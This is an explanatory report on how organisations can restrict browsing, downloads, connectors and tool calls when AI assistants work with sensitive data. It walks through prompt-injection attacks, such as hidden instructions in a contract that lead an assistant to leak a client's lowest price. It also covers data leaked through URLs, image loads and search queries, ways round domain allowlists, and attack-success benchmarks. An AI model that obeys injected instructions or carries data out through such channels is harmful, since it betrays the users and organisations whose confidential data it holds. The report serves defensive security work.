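# Restricting browsing, downloads, connectors and tool calls when AI handles sensitive work

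## What connected AI assistants can reach, and how an attacker can use that

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot are built around large language models, which on their own can only read and write text. Vendors have connected these models to other software, so an assistant can now search the web, download files, run code, look through a company mailbox and send messages from it. Many organisations want to use these features with sensitive data, such as client files, medical records or the terms of an unannounced deal. Data is sensitive if disclosing it to outsiders would do serious harm or break a legal duty.

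Outsiders can use the same features to steal that data. They can plant instructions in a document or web page that the assistant will later read. If the assistant follows those instructions, it can use its tools to send confidential material out. Organisations therefore have to decide which tools to leave on for which work. Some products offer a single switch for this, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

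### How a tool call works

A tool is a function that an AI model can call to fetch information or to act. The model itself runs nothing. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it emits a structured request, ordinary software carries the request out, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI illustrates the sequence for developers with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The application sends the model the user's question, along with a list of the tools available. One of them looks up the weather for a given place.
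2. The model replies with a request to run that tool for "Paris".
3. The application reads the request and runs the lookup.
4. The application sends everything back to the model: the tool list, the question, the request and the result, say 25 degrees.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or asks for another tool call.

An organisation can set a firm limit at the third step, because the software can refuse a request regardless of what the model has written. Outside text enters at the fourth step. When a search returns a web page, the page is added to the same body of text as the user's question, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it.

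This loop can run many times before the user sees anything. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search, page fetching and code execution, and one request may trigger several searches there before any reply comes back. A session is one continuous run of this kind, in which everything the assistant has read can influence what it does next, so a page it opened in the first minute can still affect an email it writes in the twentieth.

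### Browsing, files, code and connectors

Browsing ranges from a plain search to control of a full web browser. Anthropic notes that a browser agent can visit web pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that any page, embedded document or advertisement it meets could carry malicious instructions. Downloading brings a whole outside file into the session. With code execution, the model writes a short program and a computer runs it, for example to compare two long spreadsheets.

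A connector links the assistant to an outside account or company system. OpenAI calls its connectors apps. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a user who has connected Google Drive or Slack can ask ChatGPT to find a file, summarise a document or look up a message, and some apps can also create or change things in the connected service. Users choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval, from every time to (for some apps) never. This setting doesn't change what the app can reach, which depends on the account behind it, the permissions the user approved when connecting it, and any limits the employer has set. Some users can also set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so an email from a stranger can start a session without the user present.

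Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to AI applications that Anthropic released in November 2024. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes it as the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An agent here is an assistant that plans and acts over several steps with little supervision. For example, a company can put an MCP "server" in front of its document system, and any assistant that supports the protocol can then read documents through the server or call the functions it offers.

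Use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has grown very fast. Its maintainers (2026) reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls reached 98 times their January level in August. Part of the reason is that one request often produces several calls. To help a user prepare for a meeting, an assistant may check the calendar, recent Slack messages, related emails and documents in Google Drive.

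A shared standard does not make the connections safe. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications must get the user's consent before running a tool, and should distrust a tool's description of itself unless it comes from a trusted server. The specification's authors concede that the protocol cannot enforce any of this, so the duty falls on whoever builds the application. (The July 2026 version also abolished "sessions", but there the word meant a technical link between one request and the next. Text that an assistant has already read still influences its later actions.)

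### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing, because a third party slips misleading text into the conversation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an employer that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

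In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model out of its rules, for example to get a recipe for napalm. Prompt injection instead makes the user the victim, who may only have asked for a summary. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection because they see the risk as a rude or dangerous answer that mostly embarrasses the vendor.

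An attacker can work through untrusted content, which is any text, image or file that someone outside the trusted group could have written or altered. This includes incoming email and nearly all of the web. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) uses a harmless experiment to show that such content can arrive in an ordinary document. Howard gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version also contained a sixth problem that was invisible to a person looking at the page but readable by software extracting the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

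People have begun to try this outside the laboratory. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on any scale. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes invisible text in a US court filing. In separate demonstrations by researchers, xAI's Grok leaked personal information and Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked a password (SC Media, *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, 2026).

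### Why models cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a surname, and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the command's structure before the user's text goes in, so the database never treats that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for language models. SQL's grammar separates commands from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C writes that a language model holds neither "instructions" nor "data", "only ever 'next token'", the next fragment of text to predict.

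Developers try to add the missing boundary by labelling each stretch of text as the user's words, the model's own or a tool's output, and by training models to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels register inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. When a passage's style and label disagreed, the model's internal activity followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's registered as a user's even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

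*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way with no enforced separation between them. The proof still allows for models that fail very rarely, and the best models now fail much less often than earlier ones did.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually cannot, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Claude Opus 5, released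 in July 2026, did better still. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's figures, reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan.

Results like these depend on what the attacker asks for. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used a standard test for agents to compare fixed, unrelated goals with goals close to the user's own task. With the closer goals, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.4% against Opus 5 and from 0.8% to 13.7% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those goals were to cause wrong results, not to steal data, so the figures do not measure leaks. They suggest that a model that ignores an irrelevant command may still follow one that sounds like part of the job. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

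### A contract review that leaks

Suppose a lawyer receives a draft contract from the other side and asks an AI assistant to compare it with the client's confidential files. Those files include earlier drafts and a memo stating the lowest price the client would accept. The assistant can reach the firm's file store through a connector, browse the web, and send email from the lawyer's account. The contract is untrusted content because the other side wrote it and anyone who handled the file on the way could have changed it.

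Somebody has added an instruction that the lawyer cannot see on the page. When the assistant opens the contract, it reads the instruction along with the rest of the text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attempts now resemble social engineering, which deceives people with a plausible story. The instruction therefore probably does not look like an attack and might pass for a routine step in the review.

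If the model follows the instruction, it first requests the price memo from the file store. The software loads the memo's contents into the session, because the lawyer's account has permission to read it and a genuine comparison might need it. The model then writes a request that sends some of those contents out, in an email or in a visit to a web address that the attacker controls. Once the software executes that request, the other side knows the client's lowest price.

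This last step is exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone not entitled to have it. Email and browsing served as outbound channels, which are effects of a session that someone outside the trusted group can observe and so use to receive data. The attacker didn't have to break into anything, because the assistant used its own legitimate powers on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, and David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable". The theft still required private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel in the same session.

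The lawyer may never find out about the attack. In nearly all of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the assistant's final answer gave no hint of it, and 8,648 attempts still succeeded. There is usually a log of the tool calls, but few people read it after a routine comparison.

OpenAI says ChatGPT refused most of the attempts of this kind that it knows about. It also says a further check looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks it or asks the user. Yet one attack reported by outside researchers in 2025 worked half the time in testing. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive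 tasks, which, taken literally, rules out the contract review.

### Risks that tool restrictions do not address

Switching off browsing and email would have stopped this leak, but it would not change what the provider does with the files, which reach its servers with or without tools. Training and storage depend on the account type, its settings and the contract. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that the company does not train on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default, while on personal plans a user setting controls whether it trains on eligible conversations. Storage is controlled separately, and disconnecting an app does not automatically delete the chats and saved files that already contain its data.

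Tool restrictions also do not help when staff use the wrong product. A colleague who pastes the price memo into a personal chatbot account has disclosed it before any tool runs, and the firm's settings do not apply there. OpenAI lets an Enterprise customer stop people from connecting certain work accounts to ChatGPT workspaces outside the organisation, but this does not prevent copying and pasting.

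With every tool off, the model can still misread an indemnity clause or invent one, so the lawyer still has to check its work against the documents. An attacker could also cause a wrong answer by hiding an instruction in the contract to leave an unfavourable clause out of the comparison. Closing the outbound channels would not prevent this, because the attack works without any data leaving the session.

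## Which features can carry data out

In the contract review, email and browsing carried the client's lowest price to the other side. Several other features could have done the same, including some that people wouldn't normally describe as sending data.

### The test for an outbound channel

A feature is an outbound channel if someone outside the trusted group could observe its effects. The trusted group is everyone entitled to have the data, which for the price memo means the client and the lawyers working on the deal. The effect may be a message, a line in a website's log or a new comment on a document. To classify a feature, whatever it is called, an administrator has to ask what trace it leaves and who can see it.

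OpenAI applies much the same test to connected apps. Its help page *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators not to enable an action that changes something in an outside service unless they can confirm that a malicious actor would not see the result.

An agent's actions can reveal data without stating it. *AgentTell* (2026) examines whether a website can infer a private fact, such as which health provider holds a user's records, from an agent's behaviour. The agents browse with the user's accounts and are instructed not to tell any website about those accounts or the user's personal details. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a system called SNOOP reconstructs a user's question from the sequence of web pages the agent selected. Over several rounds, it combines the reconstructed questions into a profile of the user.

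The risk also depends on who the outsider is. An attacker who runs a website can read its logs directly, whereas a search company sees many queries but has no reason to pass them to an attacker. The definition covers both because disclosure to either may break a legal duty. The table applies the definition to the main features of current assistants.

| Feature | What leaves the session | Who outside could see it |
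|---|---|---|
| Live page visit | The address requested, and anything the assistant types into the page | The site's operator |
| Web search | The words of the query | The search provider, and anyone able to monitor the queries |
| Image loaded from the web | The image's address | The operator of the server that stores the image |
| Link offered to the user | Nothing until a person or program opens it, then the address | The operator of the linked site |
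| File download | The request for the file | The operator of the server that stores the file |
| Generated code with network access | Anything the code can read | The operator of any site the code can reach |
| Connector read | Search terms or the name of a file | The connected service |
| Connector write | The new or changed content | Everyone with access to the place where it appears |
| Call to a third-party MCP server | The details in the request | The server's operator |

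### Why reading can send data and writing may not

An action that fetches information can also send data out. Product settings usually classify such actions as reads, and actions that create or change something as writes. Opening a web page is a read, but the assistant's request also sends the page's address to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log these addresses, and that an address can contain extra text such as a document title.

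OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of an assistant that can look up customers in a company database but cannot change anything there. If the assistant can also fetch web pages, a hostile page could get it to include a customer's email address in the next URL it requests. This would send the customer's details outside the company even though the assistant had only read data.

Writing data may not expose it to anyone outside. If the lawyer's assistant saves its comparison in a folder that only the deal team can open, the other side can't see it as long as the folder's permissions stay the same.

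Comments on shared documents are harder to classify because only some of them send data outside the firm. A comment on an internal draft stays within the firm. If the other side's lawyers can open the draft, they can read the comment too, and deleting it later won't help if the service has already emailed it to them. Somebody therefore has to check who can read each document to determine whether a general permission to "add comments" opens an outbound channel.

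### Pages, images and links

Users can see some page visits, but many requests happen in the background. OpenAI says users may never notice the requests that load embedded images and link previews. To display an image stored elsewhere on the web, software sends the image's address to the server that hosts it, so showing an image in an answer can send out any data contained in its address. OpenAI's developer guide warns against embedding image addresses from a tool's output unless the developer trusts the sites behind them.

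A link in an answer sends data only when someone clicks it or a program fetches a preview. The site then receives the whole address, including anything the assistant put in it. When ChatGPT cannot verify a link, it warns users that the address may include information from their conversation. This leaves the decision to the user, who may be in a hurry. OpenAI notes that people can learn to click through frequent warnings without thinking.

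### Search queries

When an assistant searches the web, it normally writes its own query and sends it to a search provider. Microsoft 365 Copilot sends Bing a few words based on the user's prompt, and sometimes on a document the user has open or has mentioned. In one of Microsoft's fictional examples, a user writes that their company may acquire Fabrikam and asks for financial information. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", leaving out the acquisition. In another, a user asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product called Contoso. The query contains the colleague's name and nearly the whole question, although the answer exists only in the company's own files.

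Microsoft removes user and company identifiers from these Bing queries, treats them as confidential and promises not to train foundation models on them. But its standard data protection addendum does not apply to them, nor do its commitments on US health privacy law (HIPAA) or on keeping data within the EU. ChatGPT also uses Bing for its business customers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, the queries reach Bing without account details or IP addresses, but sometimes with an approximate location. ChatGPT for Healthcare does not use Bing.

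A web search can disclose a secret contained in the query, even if the user's name is removed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks about cancer drugs aimed at CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for a particular drug by name. Many companies already know about CCR8, but suppose a laboratory has privately discovered that some neglected protein drives a disease. A query linking the protein to the disease would disclose the idea to the search provider, even if there is no attacker and search works as intended.

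A series of harmless queries can also reveal more than any one of them. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to alternate between private company documents and the public web. A second model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to infer private facts from them. In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a fictional grocer, Lee's Market. It then finds the answer in a private document and searches the web for something else connected with 15%. An observer who sees all three queries can guess that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%.

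When a research agent ran on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, an observer watching its search queries recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Instructions to protect privacy had inconsistent effects across models. Training the small model for both privacy and task success cut the recovery rate to 6.5%, and its task accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Gurung and colleagues call the set-up a stress test because the observer saw every query and the tasks encouraged leaks. All six of their research agents ran on open models, so the rates may not carry over to the leading commercial assistants. The results still show that a company can leak data through search without anyone attacking it.

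### Downloads and generated code

Downloads usually send little data out. If the assistant fetches a published report from its normal address, the server's operator learns only that someone requested it. Downloads become a stronger outbound channel if the assistant can compose the address, because it can then put data into the request, as it can with a web page. A downloaded report may contain hidden instructions, but fetching it from its normal address still counts as a weak outbound channel under the definition. The danger comes from what the assistant can do after reading the instructions. Blocking downloads alone does not keep such instructions out, because a user who uploads the same file by hand also brings them in.

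Generated code with unrestricted internet access can send entire files to any server that will accept them, without a browser or an email account. Without network access, the code can still process confidential files, but its results only go back into the session, where another tool could send them out.

### Connectors and third-party servers

Searching the company's own Google Drive exposes little, because the assistant sends only a few search terms to a service that already stores the documents. OpenAI treats reads from trusted apps mainly as sources of sensitive data, which the assistant could then leak some other way. A request exposes more when the connected service belongs to an outsider who does not already have the information. A market-data vendor, for example, learns which company the user is researching.

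MCP servers run by third parties can also carry data out, because each call sends the operator whatever details the assistant filled in, even if the tool is only meant to look something up. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) tells organisations to treat any data sent to a custom MCP server as shared externally. An app receives only what the assistant includes in each request, not the user's saved memories or a general feed of personal data. But the operator defines the tool and so decides which details the assistant is asked to supply. OpenAI's developer guide warns that a server may request data the customer would not want to share, and that its tools may change unexpectedly. Anthropic likewise describes custom connectors as "unverified third-party services".

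A company can also run an MCP server itself. OpenAI still counts that server as outside its systems, but the company's data reaches an outsider only if the server passes it on.

### Cached pages and company indexes

An organisation can often narrow a channel without closing it, for example by giving the assistant stored copies of web pages to browse. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that has ChatGPT use pages OpenAI has already collected. The site then receives no request when the user asks a question, so an attacker cannot read data out of its logs. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside the company's controlled network.

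Stored pages can still be out of date or contain false information or malicious instructions, and ChatGPT cannot open a page that OpenAI has not stored. OpenAI makes a weaker claim about search queries than about page visits. It says offline search is designed to reduce the chance that queries go to an outside search provider, depending on how the workspace is configured. A laboratory with a secret research idea should confirm with OpenAI where its queries go.

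A pre-built index does something similar for company files. ChatGPT's "sync" apps copy approved content from services such as Google Drive and SharePoint into an encrypted index, which is updated every hour. The assistant can search this index without contacting the outside service each time, which removes some outbound requests. But the assistant can still read confidential files, and any other open channel could still carry their contents out. Someone who loses access to a file may be able to find it through the index until the next update.

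### Restricting which addresses the assistant can open

If the work needs live pages, software can refuse addresses the model has composed. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests limiting a travel assistant to addresses returned by trusted sources. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a similar rule for Claude, which could open an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or search results. This prevents the model from sending out a secret in an address it composed.

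ChatGPT compares each web address with a list compiled by a separate crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already found that exact address on the public web, the address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning. OpenAI says a wider check based on this idea also covers searches by ChatGPT's deep research feature.

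Under either rule, a site's operator still learns that someone opened the page, and the page may still contain hostile text. Anthropic acknowledges a "residual risk" and advises developers to use its fetch tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer. The rule had allowed Claude to follow links in pages it had already fetched, which a hostile site could exploit. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

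### Domain allowlists

A domain allowlist permits connections only to named sites, which blocks connections to an attacker's server under any other name. However, matching names reliably is difficult. OpenAI notes that a link to a trusted site may redirect to a different one, so a filter that checks only the starting address can miss the final destination. Anthropic warns that letters from other alphabets can make two different domain names look identical.

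Even a perfect filter leaves a channel open if an allowed site accepts uploads. The assistant could send data to a reputable site where the attacker has an account. Software developers often face this problem because many sites that supply free code let anyone publish there. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made allowlist for Codex, the company's coding agent. The list has about 70 domains, including GitHub, GitLab, Google and Microsoft's Azure.

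Anthropic's research application, Claude Science, also lets generated code reach GitHub, where it can publish data as well as download it, unless the organisation turns that access off. The application blocks a fixed list of sites commonly used to move data out, such as anonymous file-upload and paste sites, and neither users nor administrators can remove entries from the list. The application also blocks cloud storage addresses that many customers share. An organisation can instead allow an address whose domain name identifies its own storage area, because a domain filter can distinguish that address from an attacker's.

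An allowlist may also cover only some of a product's connections. In Claude Science, it applies to the code Claude runs but not to the application's own connections or custom connectors. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has separate settings for web search and for the network access of the commands it runs, so an administrator who restricts only one leaves the other unchanged.

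### Limits on requests and recipients

Web requests come in several types, called methods. A GET request asks for a page, and a POST request typically submits data, such as a completed form. Customers can restrict Codex's cloud version to GET and two other methods meant for retrieval. This blocks most ordinary uploads, but data can still leave in the address that every GET request includes.

A filter can combine these checks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports using one that inspects the site, the path within it and the method of every request, and refuses anything the rules don't permit. The paper found that a rule based on the site alone was not enough, because the agents needed public software package libraries that could also contain the fix an agent was supposed to work out for itself. It concluded that each policy has to suit the task. The same applies to leaks, since a site that is safe to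 download from may not be safe to publish on.

ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can limit the assistant's emails and file sharing to recipients at approved domains. In the contract review, this would have stopped an email to the other side, but not one to a colleague who is not cleared to see the deal, because that colleague has an approved address.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends applying the same outbound controls to browsing, messaging, email, generated commands and other connections. Only one of the agents it compares, NemoClaw, filters network traffic at this level. Gaps matter because a strict allowlist for generated code gives little protection if the same session can send email to anyone.

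## The case for closing outbound channels

Closing outbound channels makes an assistant less useful, so an organisation needs a good reason to do it. The usual reason is an argument about what an attacker needs for a theft like the one in the contract review:

1. Hostile text can reach the session.
2. The model may obey it.
3. The session holds sensitive data.
4. An outbound channel is open.

An attacker can steal the data when all four conditions hold, but removing any one of them prevents the theft. An organisation can therefore choose which one to remove, and for most sensitive work the open outbound channel is the easiest to give up.

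### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the problem as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He assumes that an attacker can get the model to follow their instructions, so he does not list that as a separate condition. Meta later based its Rule of Two on a similar idea.

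Willison listed 14 products found vulnerable to data leaks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Blocking it stopped the leak but did not make the model any harder to deceive.

In *OpenAI Help*, a short post on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, Willison (2026) calls the outbound channel "by far the easiest leg to restrict" if the assistant is to stay useful. This is true of the contract review, where the assistant has to read both the other side's draft and the client's files to compare them, but can write the comparison without emailing anyone or opening a website. The lawyer can then read the comparison and send it on. The claim is weaker for work that consists of sending things, such as answering customers' emails.

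People can also create the trifecta without noticing. Willison blames MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, since a vendor can fix its own product but cannot protect someone who combines it with others. Sometimes a single server is enough, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public comments by strangers, open private code and publish changes. Willison describes a similar problem with Supabase, a database service, when customers' support messages sit in the same database as private records. An assistant that reads a hostile message could copy private records into a reply the customer can see. Supabase recommends a read-only setting, which closes that route.

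### How often models still obey hostile text

An administrator can check whether a session holds sensitive data or has an open channel, but can only estimate how likely the model is to obey a hostile instruction. That likelihood has fallen a great deal since 2025, and if it fell far enough, organisations could leave the channels open.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some changed the wording around the untrusted text, for example by repeating the user's request after it. Others trained the model to resist attacks or added a separate program to detect them. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to each defence, using automated search, optimisation and human contestants, and got success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

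Those defences and models are now old, but it is still true that a defence can block every attack on a fixed list and fail against someone who keeps trying new ones. To interpret any success rate, readers need to know how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could adapt their attacks.

Developers now publish such rates in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany a model's release. Several use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that grew out of the public competition Dziemian and colleagues described. It replays about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The table gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September. The Gemini figure comes from Anthropic's comparison.

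| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Could the attacks adapt? | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | No | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | No | 4.8% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | No | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | No | 9.2% |
| Coding, with attack detectors on | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | Yes, the attacker trained on the same scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
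| Coding, with attack detectors on | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Yes, the attacker trained on the same scenarios | 18.2% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with attack detectors on | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | Yes, the attacker trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing, with all safeguards on | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | No, testers developed the attacks against an older model | 0 of 110 scenarios |

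Scores on the benchmark have improved quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5%, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed only 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The scores are not strictly comparable between companies, because Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on and the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection. Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November.

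The scores also depend on which attacks are in the set. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, when Anthropic reported results on a set with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference.

Adaptive attacks did far better in the coding tests. Gray Swan trained an AI system called Shade to write attacks, let it practise on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic treats this as a stress test, because real attackers seldom know the exact set-up and are more likely to be caught with each retry. Still, Shade got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with Fable 5.1's detectors on, and in 38 with them off.

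In the run without detectors, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when Anthropic's filters flag a request as related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though Opus 5 did fail on requests it answered itself. An organisation that chooses a product for its newest model should ask which other models may answer instead.

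None of these percentages is the chance that a particular company will lose data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which count successful attempts in test environments. That chance also depends on how often attackers try, what they know about the set-up and what the assistant can reach.

### Why a 1% failure rate is worse when someone can retry

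Assistants sometimes disclose data with no attacker involved. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and measured a data exfiltration rate of 4.3%. Giving the model a policy on when to ask for the user's approval did not lower this rate, which was 4.5% with the policy. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

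If an assistant makes such a mistake in 1% of tasks, a firm that gives it 100 tasks should expect about one disclosure. The mistake is as likely to involve a lunch order as a price memo, and whoever receives the data may have no use for it. The firm can estimate the average loss and decide whether the assistant is worth using, as it would with any other source of error.

An attacker chooses the most valuable target and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces that to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance.

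Those attempts can target different people. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one hostile email to a thousand inboxes and wait for AI assistants to summarise it. This works for someone who wants any company's data, but an attacker after one client's lowest price has far fewer chances, because each attempt has to reach the lawyer's assistant and may look suspicious.

Real attempts are not fully independent either. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model released in February 2026, on tasks where it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 90% by the twelfth. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts, presumably because almost nothing worked in some scenarios. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts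 was 57.1%. The formula is more accurate when the success rate is low. Opus 5's 0.4% on a single attempt in the Gray Swan benchmark implies 5.8% after 15, and the measured figure was 4.8%.

In September 2025 The Economist compared AI developers to Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built their bridges stronger than necessary. Willison agrees that building on language models is a bit like physical engineering, but he rejects this approach for security, where he says "99% is a failing grade". Poor iron causes accidents, whereas an attacker will look for the 1% of cases in which a defence fails.

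That verdict is too harsh for a defence that makes attacks rare and difficult, but it is right for a session in which one successful attack would do great harm and the attacker can keep trying. The attacker can also buy the same assistant and practise on it, though without the victim's files and settings.

### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

In December 2025 David C set out the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice on designing systems around this weakness. Prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" that no product can remove, so designers should assume that an attacker may take control of the model. At worst, the attacker could then do anything that direct access to the model's tools allows. For the lawyer's assistant, those tools reach the firm's file store and the lawyer's email account.

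David C advises designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides. For example, a program that blocks every outgoing email works the same way every time, however persuasive the hostile text is. A model-based control uses an AI model to judge whether text or an action looks dangerous, so an attacker may be able to find wording that gets past it.

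David C also repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading email from strangers should not have access to tools that a stranger wouldn't be allowed to use. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the contract review, because an assistant that had opened the other side's draft could no longer open the client's files. Closing the outbound channels is less restrictive because the assistant can still read both but cannot send anything out. Some newer designs apply the rule more finely by tracking where each piece of data came from.

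Model-based controls are still worth having. Anthropic uses "probes", which inspect the results of tool calls for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. In the coding test, the probes cut the trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% of attempts to 12.8%. Anthropic's auto mode adds a second check, which reviews the assistant's own tool calls and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both the probes and this check.

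Such checks can be better than asking a person. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding assistant and approved its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than making people click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have let 11% through.

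Deterministic controls fail too, usually because someone has left a gap in them. In 2025 researchers found that Salesforce's list of trusted image sources included a domain whose registration had expired. They registered it and received customer data there. In May 2026 Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Microsoft had let the assistant email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening one of those emails could load an outside image and send data out in the request for that image.

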